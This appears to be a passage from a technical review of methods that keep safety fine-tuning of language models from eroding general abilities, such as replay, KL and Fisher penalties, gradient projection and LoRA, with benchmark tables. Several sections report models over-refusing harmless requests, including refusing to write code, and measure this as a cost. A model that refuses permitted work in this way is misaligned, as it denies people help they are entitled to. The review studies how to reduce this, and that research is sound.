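*D* is the number of fine-tuning tokens, *N* is the model's size, and the other letters except *p* are constants fitted to each kind of text. Larger models forget less, and larger fine-tuning sets cause more forgetting. In the formula, replay has the same effect as a larger model. For code, *B* is 1,512, so mixing in 1% pretraining data reduces forgetting as much as making the model 16 times larger. With the fitted constants, that 1% shrinks the middle term by a factor of about 2 for Wikipedia articles, 5 for code and 28 for mathematics.

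The 1% of pretraining text has to be varied. When Bethune and colleagues limited the supply of pretraining text during a long run, the model saw the same passages repeatedly, overfitted to them and forgot more. They also measured forgetting only by how well the model predicted pretraining text, which may not reflect skills learned in later stages, such as following instructions.

The best share of general data in safety training seems to depend on the method. *SAFEPATH* (2025) trains reasoning models on safety examples and ordinary reasoning examples, and reports that the ratio hardly mattered for an 8-billion-parameter model. Eight safety examples made the model much safer and lowered its accuracy on a science test by 1%, and adding more safety examples changed little.

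Adding more replay data can weaken the behaviour it is meant to protect. *GR-SAP* (2026) deals with the reverse problem, keeping a model safe while it learns mathematics, by mixing in safety examples. A 10% share worked best. Raising it to 30% increased Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on one jailbreak test from 0.86% to 8.07%.

#### Diluting the safety signal

General data can also undo part of what the alignment training taught, as it did with InstructGPT. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, PPO raised the 1.3-billion-parameter model's share of true answers from 31.2% to 54.6%, but with PPO-ptx the share was only 29.7%. The largest model kept most of its gain, scoring 28.4% before training, 75.5% with PPO and 71.2% with PPO-ptx. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues added 10,000 general examples to 10,000 safety examples and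 likewise lost much of the safety gain, while training took more than twice as long.

But general data can also help a model learn the new task. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that replaying pretraining data during fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's success at navigating websites by up to 4.5% and its accuracy on questions in Basque by 2%. In smaller models, the benefit disappeared when most of the data for the new task had already appeared in pretraining. Most chat models have already seen many refusals, so replay may help safety training less than it helped with Basque.

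#### The price in training time

If a developer keeps the amount of safety training fixed, a replay share of *p* multiplies the number of steps by 1/(1 − *p*). A share of 1% adds almost nothing to the run, 50% doubles it, and Ding and Wang's 83% makes it nearly six times as long. Reinforcement learning can need a lot of general data for each answer it trains on. Ouyang and colleagues chose a ratio of general data to answers that doubled their training time, because at half that ratio the loss on pretraining text often kept rising.

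Replay can sometimes offset the extra training it requires. It let Marek and colleagues use a much higher learning rate without severe forgetting, so their small models reached the target loss sooner. Nobody seems to have tested whether this works for refusal training.

### One mixture or separate stages

Developers can also teach safety and general skills together earlier in training. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Mid-Training*, did this between pretraining and chat training, using about 200 million tokens. For each safety or general prompt, the base model wrote notes on the goal, the relevant facts and the possible consequences, then its reasoning and an answer. Another model filtered the results.

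In one experiment, the share of harmful prompts varied while the total amount of data stayed fixed. With harmful prompts alone, Qwen3-4B resisted every attack but refused many harmless requests and lost general ability. A share of 25% gave the best balance.

They then used SFT on about 10,000 examples to train models that had gone through this earlier stage and models that had not. In the table, "ability" is the average score on seven general tests, and "attacks" is the share of harmful prompts that succeeded.

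| Model | SFT data | Ability, no mid-training | Attacks, no mid-training | Ability, mid-trained | Attacks, mid-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Safety only | 51.9% | 18.7% | 61.2% | 7.4% |
| | Half and half | 52.0% | 17.2% | 60.9% | 8.9% |
| | General only | 51.1% | 26.3% | 61.7% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Safety only | 66.2% | 9.9% | 75.3% | 4.5% |
| | Half and half | 65.6% | 10.8% | 74.9% | 5.5% |
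| | General only | 59.4% | 13.6% | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Safety only | 72.7% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 3.1% |
| | Half and half | 73.6% | 12.6% | 78.1% | 3.4% |
| | General only | 70.7% | 11.6% | 78.2% | 5.1% |

Replacing half of the safety examples with general ones changed ability by less than a point in every case. Safety training apparently did little damage even without the general examples, perhaps because each model had written its own reasoning for the safety examples. The *Tulu 3* experiment, which put safety examples into one large mixture, also found almost no loss of other skills.

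The mid-trained models did better on both measures, but this may be due to the training settings rather than the earlier timing. Zhao and colleagues also used the same reasoning data for ordinary SFT, starting from the same 4-billion-parameter base model as the mid-training run. Attacks succeeded 22.8% of the time after SFT and 7.5% of the time after mid-training.

The clearer advantage of mid-training is that later training undid less of the model's safety. Reinforcement learning on general prompts alone left the ordinary 4-billion-parameter model 13.2 points less safe than a run that included safety prompts, but the same gap was only 1.4 points for the mid-trained model. If developers can train general skills last without losing much safety, they have less need to protect those skills from a final round of refusal training.

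### Harmless requests that look harmful

To reduce over-refusal, the data mixed into safety training needs to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers. Ordinary general data may not help much, because a model can learn to answer everyday questions and still refuse anything that involves role-play.

In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained two Llama models on the jailbreaks that most often worked on them, using the models' own safe answers as targets. They then repeated the training with the same jailbreaks in the same order, but followed each one with a harmless prompt written in the style of a jailbreak.

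| Model | Training data | Jailbreaks succeeded | Jailbreak-like harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| | Jailbreaks only | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| | With harmless prompts | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | None | 20.1% | 14.3% | 5.1% |
| | Jailbreaks only | 1.1% | 90.0% | 55.1% |
| | With harmless prompts | 3.4% | 66.2% | 19.0% |

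Mixing in the harmless prompts reversed more than half of the increase in refusals of plain requests and lost only a small part of the safety gain. It helped less with the look-alikes, which both models still refused more than twice as often as before training. Using a random half of the jailbreaks instead of the hardest half lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's refusal rate on look-alikes to 30.0%, but 7.9% of jailbreaks then succeeded.

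### Abilities the sample leaves out

A model can also learn the replay examples without keeping the wider ability they represent. *Selective Generalization* describes this in the reverse setting, where a small set of alignment examples was meant to keep a model aligned while it learned a task. The model overfitted those examples, and weighting them enough to prevent misalignment made the model worse at the task.

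Mixing in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones does little to protect mathematics or coding ability. Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, trained four reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 safety examples and 100 harmless XSTest requests. When the safety examples were uniform refusals with no reasoning, the models still refused no more than 10% of the other XSTest requests, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B fell from 92.2% to 52.2% on MATH-500, and Qwen3-14B fell from 63.9% to 25.9% on LiveCodeBench. The DeepSeek model kept its coding score, and Qwen3-14B lost less than two points on MATH-500, so a developer who tested only one of these abilities could have missed the loss.

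## Can penalties or projections keep safety updates from doing harm?

Developers can also restrict the safety update, with or without adding general data. Penalties and small learning rates keep the model near its starting point, and projections remove the part of each update that would disturb other abilities. One projection method made models with 7 and 8 billion parameters much safer and kept their math and coding scores within about a point of the originals. But the guarantees behind such methods cover only the examples the developer sampled, and they hold only approximately in real models.

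### Penalties on moving the weights

The simplest limit adds a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values θ₀:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \frac{\mu}{2}\sum_i (\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2$$

An L2 penalty on changes to the weights treats all weights alike, although some matter far more than others to the model's existing abilities. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, gives each weight its own penalty.

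The method comes from Bayes' rule. If training means finding the most probable weights given the old data $D_A$ and the new data $D_B$, then

$$\log p(\theta|D_A, D_B) = \log p(D_B|\theta) + \log p(\theta|D_A) - \log p(D_B)$$

The first term on the right is the loss on the new task with its sign reversed, and the last term doesn't depend on the weights. Everything the model learned from the old data is in the middle term. Nobody can compute that term exactly for a large network, but it peaks at the old weights $\theta_A$, where its slope is zero. Close to the peak, a quadratic curve is therefore a good approximation:

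$$\log p(\theta|D_A) \approx \text{constant} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

Reversing the signs and adding an adjustable strength λ gives the loss that the developer minimizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{A,i})^2$$

$F_i$, the Fisher information for weight *i*, is the average of $(\partial \log \pi(y|x)/\partial\theta_i)^2$ over old prompts *x* and the model's own answers *y*. It measures how much the output probabilities change when that weight changes. Near a minimum it equals the curvature of the old loss, but computing it requires only first derivatives.

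*Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the full Fisher information as a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries, so people often keep only the diagonal. The diagonal ignores how weights work together. If an ability depends only on the sum of two weights, raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 does no damage, but the diagonal penalty is the same as for raising both by 1.

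In the two-weight model, elastic weight consolidation harms the ability much less than a uniform penalty does. Suppose again that the ability's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, and that the safety loss has a constant gradient. Lowering the safety loss by 1 with a uniform penalty moves the weights by (0.6, −0.8) and raises the ability's loss by 1.83. With elastic weight consolidation, the weights move by (0.01, −1.24) and the ability's loss rises by only 0.08. The weights move further in total, but nearly all of the movement is in the second weight, which hardly affects the ability.

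Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw this advantage in small networks that learned to recognize handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order for each task. Plain training made the networks forget earlier tasks. A uniform penalty reduced the forgetting but kept the networks from learning new tasks well, while elastic weight consolidation let them learn new tasks and remember old ones. It also let a single network learn several Atari games in turn, although that network scored lower than separate networks for each game would have.

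### KL penalties and the pull towards unsafe answers

A KL penalty measures the change in the model's output probabilities, so it permits any change to the weights that leaves the answers alone. It is closely related to elastic weight consolidation. For a small change δ in the weights, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use the approximation

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top F\,\delta$$

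where *F* is the full Fisher matrix. Elastic weight consolidation is therefore a rough substitute for a KL penalty measured on prompts from the old tasks.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on which prompts it covers. In reinforcement learning, it normally covers only the training prompts. When those are harmful requests, the penalty works against the training by pulling the model towards a reference model that is itself unsafe. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*.

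A KL penalty can pull a model strongly toward its original behavior, which does the most harm on prompts where the original model was least safe. The best model under the penalty is π* ∝ π_ref exp(*r*/β). If a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and a harmful one earns 0, training multiplies the original odds of a safe answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With β at 0.5, that factor is 7.4. A request that the model used to refuse 30% of the time is then refused 76% of the time, but a jailbreak that it refused 0.1% of the time is still refused less than 1% of the time. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and the refusal rate on the jailbreak rises to 96%.

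Niu and colleagues tested the KL penalty on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Training with GRPO and no penalty made the models safe but considerably less able. With the penalty, they kept most of their ability but lost much of the safety. The paper gives the penalty's strength, β, as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another, so it is unclear which value was used. At 0.001, the penalty's pull in this calculation would be negligible.

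The objection doesn't apply to a KL penalty measured on harmless text, such as the one that nearly eliminated forgetting when Marek and colleagues taught Llama to write Verilog. With such a penalty, a developer can keep the model's answers to ordinary questions close to the original model's and leave its answers to harmful requests free to change.

### Small learning rates and early stopping

Lowering the learning rate is the easiest limit to try, and it can make a large difference. In *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters each on about 10,000 worked medical calculations, such as a patient's stroke risk score. They compared a learning rate of one millionth with a rate five times higher. In the table, general ability is the average score on tests of mathematics, coding and instruction following.

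| Training | Medical task, low rate | General ability, low rate | Medical task, higher rate | General ability, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SFT | 53.4% | 69.2% | 55.8% | 38.1% |
| Uniform weight penalty | 50.6% | 69.7% | 55.5% | 39.5% |
| Token reweighting | 50.1% | 71.7% | 54.2% | 50.2% |

Training at the higher rate raised the medical score by 2.4 points but lowered general ability by 31 points. The uniform weight penalty recovered hardly any of that loss. Token reweighting, Lin and colleagues' own method, did better. It multiplies each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where *p* is the probability the model already gives the token and τ is an adjustable constant, so improbable tokens count for less. This method may work poorly for safety training, because the opening words of a refusal are the tokens to which an unsafe model gives the lowest probability.

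Lin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the damage for a fixed improvement Δ on the new task:

$$\text{damage} \le k_1\Delta + k_2\Delta^2\lambda$$

Here λ is the step size, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and the data. Smaller steps shrink only the second term. This agrees with their conclusion that a low learning rate reduces the loss of general ability but doesn't always eliminate it.

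A low learning rate can also prevent the model from learning the new task. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 invented authors and measured the average change on four general tests. At the ordinary rate, the model answered 83.5% of the questions about the authors correctly, up from 53.5% before training, but lost 9.6 points on the general tests. At a low rate, it lost only 1.5 points but answered just 65.8% correctly. Adding a uniform weight penalty at the ordinary rate reduced the drop on the general tests to 5.4 points with the same accuracy on the new facts, so the penalty helped much more here than in the medical experiment.

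The two tasks differ in how much the model has to learn. Lin and colleagues found that their models already assigned high probabilities to most tokens in the medical solutions, whereas no model could predict the biography of an invented author. Refusing is probably closer to the medical task, since a chat model can already refuse.

But a low learning rate doesn't always prevent a safety tax. In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues also used a rate of one millionth when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 safety examples with SFT, and the model's IFEval score still fell from 64.3% to 57.3%.

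#### A rate that follows the loss

Prashant and colleagues propose changing the learning rate during training. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the damage from one step of plain gradient descent is at most

$$C_1\,\eta\sqrt{\mathcal{L}} + C_2\,\eta^2\mathcal{L}$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the current batch of training examples. Their method, FINCH, sets η in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\mathcal{L}}$, up to a maximum. If the loss falls from 4 to 1, the learning rate doubles. The model therefore takes its smallest steps at the beginning, when the new data is least familiar.

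With this schedule, Qwen3-4B answered 83.3% of the author questions correctly and lost nothing on the general tests. Llama-3-8B lost 1.2 points instead of 9.0 and learned the facts slightly better. The experiments support the schedule better than the proof does, because Prashant and colleagues trained with a version of Adam. Adam's steps don't shrink with the gradients, so raising the learning rate late in safety training could add to the slow random drift that Luo and colleagues measured.

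#### Stopping early

A developer can also stop training sooner. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance moved, so stopping halfway along a straight path avoids three-quarters of the damage but gives up only half of the safety gain.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues included early stopping in their comparison on scrambled digits. They stopped training on each task once the error on all the tasks so far had risen for more than five checks, then restored the best weights. Even with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the networks kept getting worse as the number of tasks grew.

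### Projecting the gradient

Gradient projection removes only the part of a safety update that overlaps with the gradients of other abilities, whereas a lower learning rate shrinks the useful and harmful parts alike. Sun and colleagues developed a version for safety training called orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA).

The developer starts with a small set of examples for each ability to be protected. Sun and colleagues used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones. They computed one gradient for each set and turned the gradients into an orthonormal basis, a set of directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. For two gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the calculation is

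$$u_1 = \frac{g_1}{\lVert g_1\rVert}, \qquad v_2 = g_2 - (g_2\cdot u_1)\,u_1, \qquad u_2 = \frac{v_2}{\lVert v_2\rVert}$$

If $v_2$ is very short, the second gradient adds almost nothing new and the method drops it. The method then subtracts from each safety gradient everything that lies along the basis:

$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - \sum_j (g_{\text{safe}}\cdot u_j)\,u_j$$

In the two-weight example, the ability's gradient is (1, 0) and the safety gradient is (−0.6, 0.8). Their inner product is −0.6, so the method subtracts −0.6 × (1, 0) and leaves (0, 0.8). To first order, the resulting step doesn't change the ability's loss, and it lowers the safety loss 64% as fast as the original step. The replay step had the same direction but lowered the safety loss only 40% as fast as the original.

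Sun and colleagues prove that no other direction lowers the safety loss faster while leaving all the sampled losses unchanged to first order. But protecting more abilities leaves fewer directions for the safety update. If a second ability had the gradient (0.6, 0.8), $v_2$ would be (0, 0.8), the basis would cover both weights, and the projection would remove the whole safety update. A real model has billions of weights, so removing two directions leaves many others.

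The method also removes any part of a safety gradient that would have improved the ability, so (0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8) too.

#### What the projection preserved

Sun and colleagues trained two models with and without the projection. In the table, jailbreak resistance is the average score against two kinds of attack on the StrongREJECT test.

| Model | Training | Jailbreak resistance | IFEval | SimpleQA |
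|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 56.6% | 67.3% | 1.90% |
| | SFT | 97.3% | 57.1% | 0.72% |
| | SFT, projected | 94.8% | 60.3% | 2.88% |
| | DPO | 97.7% | 41.2% | 0.25% |
| | DPO, projected | 85.9% | 63.8% | 3.05% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 44.8% | 64.3% | 3.33% |
| | SFT | 90.5% | 57.3% | 0.79% |
| | SFT, projected | 87.4% | 63.0% | 3.61% |
| | DPO | 63.6% | 63.2% | 1.57% |
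| | DPO, projected | 72.6% | 63.4% | 3.35% |

With SFT, the projection restored most of Qwen's lost ability to follow instructions, but only about a third of Llama's. With DPO, Llama's IFEval score recovered almost completely, but its resistance to jailbreaks fell by nearly 12 points, so the projection may have achieved some of the recovery by weakening safety. Qwen became both safer and more accurate with DPO. The theory doesn't predict that extra safety, because removing part of a gradient can only reduce the safety gain from a single step.

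The SimpleQA gains are large in relative terms but amount to few additional correct answers. Qwen's improvement from 0.79% to 3.61% after SFT is about 120 more correct answers out of 4,326 questions. The unprojected model may also have declined questions that it could have answered.

Computing the extra gradients for the projection lengthened SFT on Qwen from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. With DPO, only 50 examples per ability were needed to protect SimpleQA scores as well as 200 did, and 100 were enough for IFEval.

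#### Why the basis goes stale

An ability's gradient changes as training updates the weights, so Sun and colleagues recomputed the basis every 5 steps for DPO and every 30 for SFT. They also tried other intervals with DPO on Qwen.

| Basis recomputed | Jailbreak resistance | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6% | 63.2% | 1.57% |
| Never | 65.1% | 60.8% | 1.50% |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0% | 61.9% | 2.91% |
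| Every 5 steps | 72.6% | 63.4% | 3.35% |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6% | 59.9% | 3.49% |

Without recomputing, the projection did not help factual recall, even though the run lasted only about 78 steps. The same happened with SFT, where the SimpleQA score was 1.02% with a fixed basis and 3.61% with one recomputed every 30 steps. Other abilities didn't follow this pattern. IFEval scores went up and down, and with DPO the fixed basis gave the best MMLU score, 74.9%.

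The two-weight model shows why recomputing the basis can matter so much. A perfectly learned ability starts with a gradient of zero, so the method has nothing to protect. After one safety step, the ability's gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. A basis computed at that point changes the safety gradient to about (0.01, 0.79), which almost stops movement along the steep first weight. If the basis were computed only at the start, the method would never limit this movement.

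### Protecting the model's stored inputs

Niu and colleagues' method, NSPO, protects the outputs of each layer instead of the loss on each ability. Most of a language model's weights are in matrices. A matrix *W* takes an input vector *k*, which encodes a token at that point in the network, and produces the output *Wk*. Niu and colleagues ran 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code through the original model and stored the inputs to each matrix as the columns of a large matrix *K*. If safety training changes *W* by Δ, the outputs for those inputs stay the same as long as

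$$\Delta K = 0, \qquad \text{because} \qquad (W + \Delta)K = WK + \Delta K = WK$$

An update that meets this condition lies in the null space of *K*. To find the permitted directions, Niu and colleagues compute $KK^\top$, which is much smaller than *K* because a layer has far fewer dimensions than the sample has tokens. They split it into eigenvectors, each of which has an eigenvalue showing how strongly the stored inputs extend in that direction. They keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are practically zero as the columns of a matrix $\hat U$, and multiply every safety gradient *G* by a projection matrix:

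$$\tilde G = G\,\hat U \hat U^\top$$

The toy model that could begin its replies only with "Sure" or "Sorry" shows the effect. It represented the nerve gas request as (1, 1) and the bread request as (0, 1). If the bread request is the only stored input, the only permitted direction is (1, 0), so the gradient (−0.73, −0.73) becomes (−0.73, 0). With the projection, the chance of refusing the nerve gas request is 43% after one step and 67% after three, while the chance of refusing the bread request stays at 12%. Without the projection, the chance of refusing the nerve gas request is 61% after one step.

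This protection is exact no matter how far the weights move, whereas OGPSA's holds only for small steps. It also holds across the whole network, because if the first layer gives the same outputs for the stored examples, the next layer receives the same inputs, and so on to the last layer.

#### Mathematics, code and safety

Niu and colleagues combined the projection with GRPO and removed the KL penalty. They trained on about 11,000 prompts from a public safety dataset, using rewards from a separate safety classifier. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench contain harmful requests, and OlympiadBench contains competition problems in mathematics and physics.

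| Test | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, before | After | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5% | 0.2% | 13.8% | 0.5% |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 19.5% |
| GSM8K | 75.4% | 76.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% |
| MATH | 27.6% | 27.1% | 74.8% | 75.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.7% | 5.0% | 37.8% | 39.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.4% | 13.4% | 24.1% | 24.1% |

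NSPO made both Llama and Qwen much safer with no clear loss in mathematics or code. Llama is the stronger test, because DPO on the same dataset's safety labels lowered its GSM8K score to 62.6% but lowered Qwen's by only one point. Llama's largest loss with NSPO was in AlpacaEval, where its answers to general instructions beat those of an old 7-billion-parameter model 93.2% of the time, down from 96.2%.

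These results don't rule out over-refusal. The seven safety tests in the main comparison used harmful requests and attacks, and Sun and colleagues used only the harmful half of XSTest. A model that had begun to refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones would score just as well on such tests.

NSPO also adds fairly little training time. A training step on Qwen took 102 seconds, compared with 94 for GRPO without a KL penalty and 129 for GRPO with one.

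### How far the guarantees reach

Both methods' guarantees cover only the examples that the developer sampled. OGPSA did not protect one ability that was left out of the sample. Qwen's score on AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately altered text, fell from 77.6% to 69.5% after SFT without the projection and to 69.7% with it.

However, protection sometimes extended beyond the abilities sampled. When Sun and colleagues sampled only grade-school mathematics, Qwen's SimpleQA score after SFT still rose from 0.79% to 3.44%. Skill at arithmetic probably doesn't help a model recall obscure facts, so the mathematics gradient may have protected something the two tests share, such as the habit of answering questions instead of declining them. Niu and colleagues saw a similar effect on GSM8K, where Qwen scored 83.2% after training when the stored inputs were only code and 82.9% when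 they were only mathematics.

#### Almost no direction is completely free

NSPO's exact guarantee requires eigenvalues of zero, which Niu and colleagues note are rare in practice. Their 1,000 examples contain far more tokens than a layer has dimensions, so the stored inputs have at least a small component in nearly every direction. Restricting updates to eigenvectors with eigenvalues of zero would permit almost no training, so they discard only those with eigenvalues above 0.0005 and let training use the rest.

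The threshold limits the error in a single matrix. If the update uses only directions with eigenvalues up to ε, then

$$\lVert \Delta K\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

With the threshold ε at 0.0005, an update of size 1 changes the outputs for all the stored inputs by at most 0.022 in total. That is small, but the next layer receives inputs that differ slightly from the stored ones, and the errors can grow through dozens of layers. Raising ε a hundredfold barely changed Qwen's scores, so its exact value may not matter much for this model.

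In an older experiment that gives reason for caution, Kirkpatrick and colleagues added random noise to the weights of a network that played the Atari game Breakout. They added it only in directions that should have had no effect according to the Fisher information, but the network still played worse. They concluded that their estimate was too confident about which weights didn't matter.

#### Adam can undo the projection

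The proofs for both methods assume plain gradient descent. Adam rescales each weight's update separately, which can turn a harmless direction into a harmful one. Suppose an ability's gradient is (1, 8) and the projected safety gradient is (0.8, −0.1), at right angles to it. Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, in the direction (−1, 1), which raises the ability's loss. Developers who use Adam could avoid this by projecting the final update instead of the gradient.

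#### Curvature can bend the path

Springer and colleagues question whether orthogonality can last at all. They studied the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless tasks weakens a model's safety, but the argument works equally well for safety training that weakens mathematics. Let *g* be the gradient of the new task. After training for a short time *t*, the weights have moved by

$$\theta(t) - \theta_0 \approx -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g$$

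The first term may be at right angles to every direction that the old skill depends on, but the second term, which describes how the gradient turns as the weights move, can point into those directions. The harmful movement then grows as $t^2$. The damage grows as the square of that movement, or $t^4$, so doubling the length of a short run multiplies the damage by 16.

This is a strong objection to checking for conflict once and then training freely. It is weaker against methods that project every update, because they keep removing movement into the protected directions. However, the sensitive directions may still change, which would explain why Sun and colleagues' fixed basis stopped protecting factual recall. Springer and colleagues accept that a projection could work if the developer continually updated it.

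The $t^4$ law is also less well tested than the idea behind it. The proof assumes that the original model is perfect at the skill, and it applies only early in training. In experiments on two models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, Springer and colleagues measured how much each fine-tuning update overlapped with the directions to which safety is most sensitive. When they trained all the weights, the overlap mostly distinguished the datasets that damaged safety from those that didn't. It didn't when they used LoRA, and they didn't test whether a projection would have prevented the damage.

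NSPO's projection matrix is fixed for the whole run, so it could become outdated too if small errors gradually change the inputs to later layers. Its good results suggest that the matrix didn't become seriously outdated in a run of 11,000 prompts. For longer runs, a developer could rerun the stored examples partway through training and rebuild the matrix if the layer inputs they produce had changed.

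## Is it enough to change only a few weights?

Training well under 1% of a model's weights can be enough to make it refuse harmful requests. In reasoning models, this has harmed mathematical, scientific and coding ability much less than training all the weights on the same refusals. The evidence is weaker for ordinary chat models, where one experiment found no such advantage.

Parameter isolation limits which weights can change during training, whereas a projection limits the directions in which they can change. Developers can freeze the weights that matter for other skills, train only chosen layers or neurons, or freeze all the original weights and train a small added component.

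### Freezing weights that other skills need

Xie and colleagues describe RPSA as one of the existing remedies for the safety tax. It uses the diagonal of the Fisher information to find the weights most critical to reasoning, then freezes them during safety training. This amounts to elastic weight consolidation with an infinite penalty on changing the frozen weights and no penalty on changing the rest.

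In the two-weight model, the ability's loss has a curvature of 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, so freezing the first weight works well. Lowering the safety loss by 1 then moves the second weight by 1.25 and raises the ability's loss by 0.08, about the same as with elastic weight consolidation. Freezing is cruder in a large model because it puts no limit on how far a weight just below the cutoff for freezing can move, and it prevents any change to a weight that matters to both reasoning and safety.

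In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the reverse problem. They tested whether freezing most of a model's weights could keep it safe while it learned something else. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics, changing only the 10% of weights that mattered least to safety. Its GSM8K score rose from 71.1% to 78.0%, and its rate of harmful answers barely changed, from 15.0% to 15.6%. Training a random 10% of the weights improved its mathematics just as much but raised the rate of harmful answers to 26.1%.

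The model could evidently learn the same skill by changing different sets of weights. That is encouraging for safety training, since refusing is probably easier to learn than mathematics. But reasoning may depend on more of the network than refusing does, which would leave fewer weights that are safe to change.

### Adding a small trainable part

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and adds the product of two small matrices:

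$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

*B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and α is a constant that scales the update. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the update can have. Training changes only the *r*(*d* + *k*) numbers in *A* and *B*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, rank 1 means training 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about one for every 2,000.

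With rank 1, *B* is a single column *b* and *A* is a single row *a*. The change in the matrix's output for an input *x* is then

$$\Delta W x = \alpha\,(a\cdot x)\,b$$

The update adds *b* to the output in proportion to the input's component along *a*. If the inputs for a mathematics problem have no component along *a*, the update doesn't change the outputs.

LoRA doesn't guarantee this, because it limits how many directions the weights can change in, but not which ones. The toy model that could begin its replies only with "Sure" or "Sorry" had a matrix with a single row, so every update to that matrix had rank 1. Its one training step still made the model more likely to refuse the bread request.

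### Rank 1 against full training

The main evidence for LoRA as a remedy comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA Is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. They followed the setup in which Huang and colleagues found the safety tax, including its DirectRefusal data. They trained three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1: two Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion. They made five passes through the data with full training and ten with LoRA. By default, they used rank 1 and added LoRA only to the feed-forward layers.

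They first measured how many directions full training had changed. They used the stable rank, which is the sum of the squares of a matrix's singular values (the sizes of its independent components) divided by the largest square:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

An update with 50 equally large components has a stable rank of 50, while one with a single dominant component has a stable rank near 1. In most layers of the 14-billion-parameter model, the update's stable rank was between about 40 and 100. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspected that refusal needs far fewer directions, partly because earlier work had linked it to a single direction in the activations. They also suspected that the unnecessary changes were damaging reasoning.

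The models answered each question in AIME 2024, GPQA, HumanEval+ and MBPP+ eight times. Full training made them safe but lowered their accuracy. With LoRA, the best versions of the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher than the original on every test and were about three percentage points less safe than the fully trained model. The 14-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA was about as safe as with full training but lost a little accuracy on every test.

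The small gains at 7 billion parameters may be partly luck, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman saved the model after each of ten training passes and compared the best versions. They also trained both methods at a learning rate of 0.00005, which is 50 times the rate at which Lin and colleagues found that full training on medical calculations caused little loss of general ability. A lower rate for full training might therefore have narrowed the gap. The safety measure covered refusal of plainly worded harmful requests but not resistance to jailbreaks.

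#### Refusing to write code

Some of the coding loss after full training came from refusals. The standard software for HumanEval+ and MBPP+ starts each answer with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman removed this sentence because it pushed the fully trained model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. The sentence also made reasoning models skip their chain of thought.

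They suspect that the same sentence distorted the coding scores in *SafeChain*, where Jiang and colleagues reported that safety training preserved performance. The original reasoning model had scored unusually low and the fully trained version unusually high. This weakens the *SafeChain* evidence on code, though not on mathematics. It also suggests that some of the coding ability was only hidden, since one added sentence could restore it.

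#### A second test of LoRA

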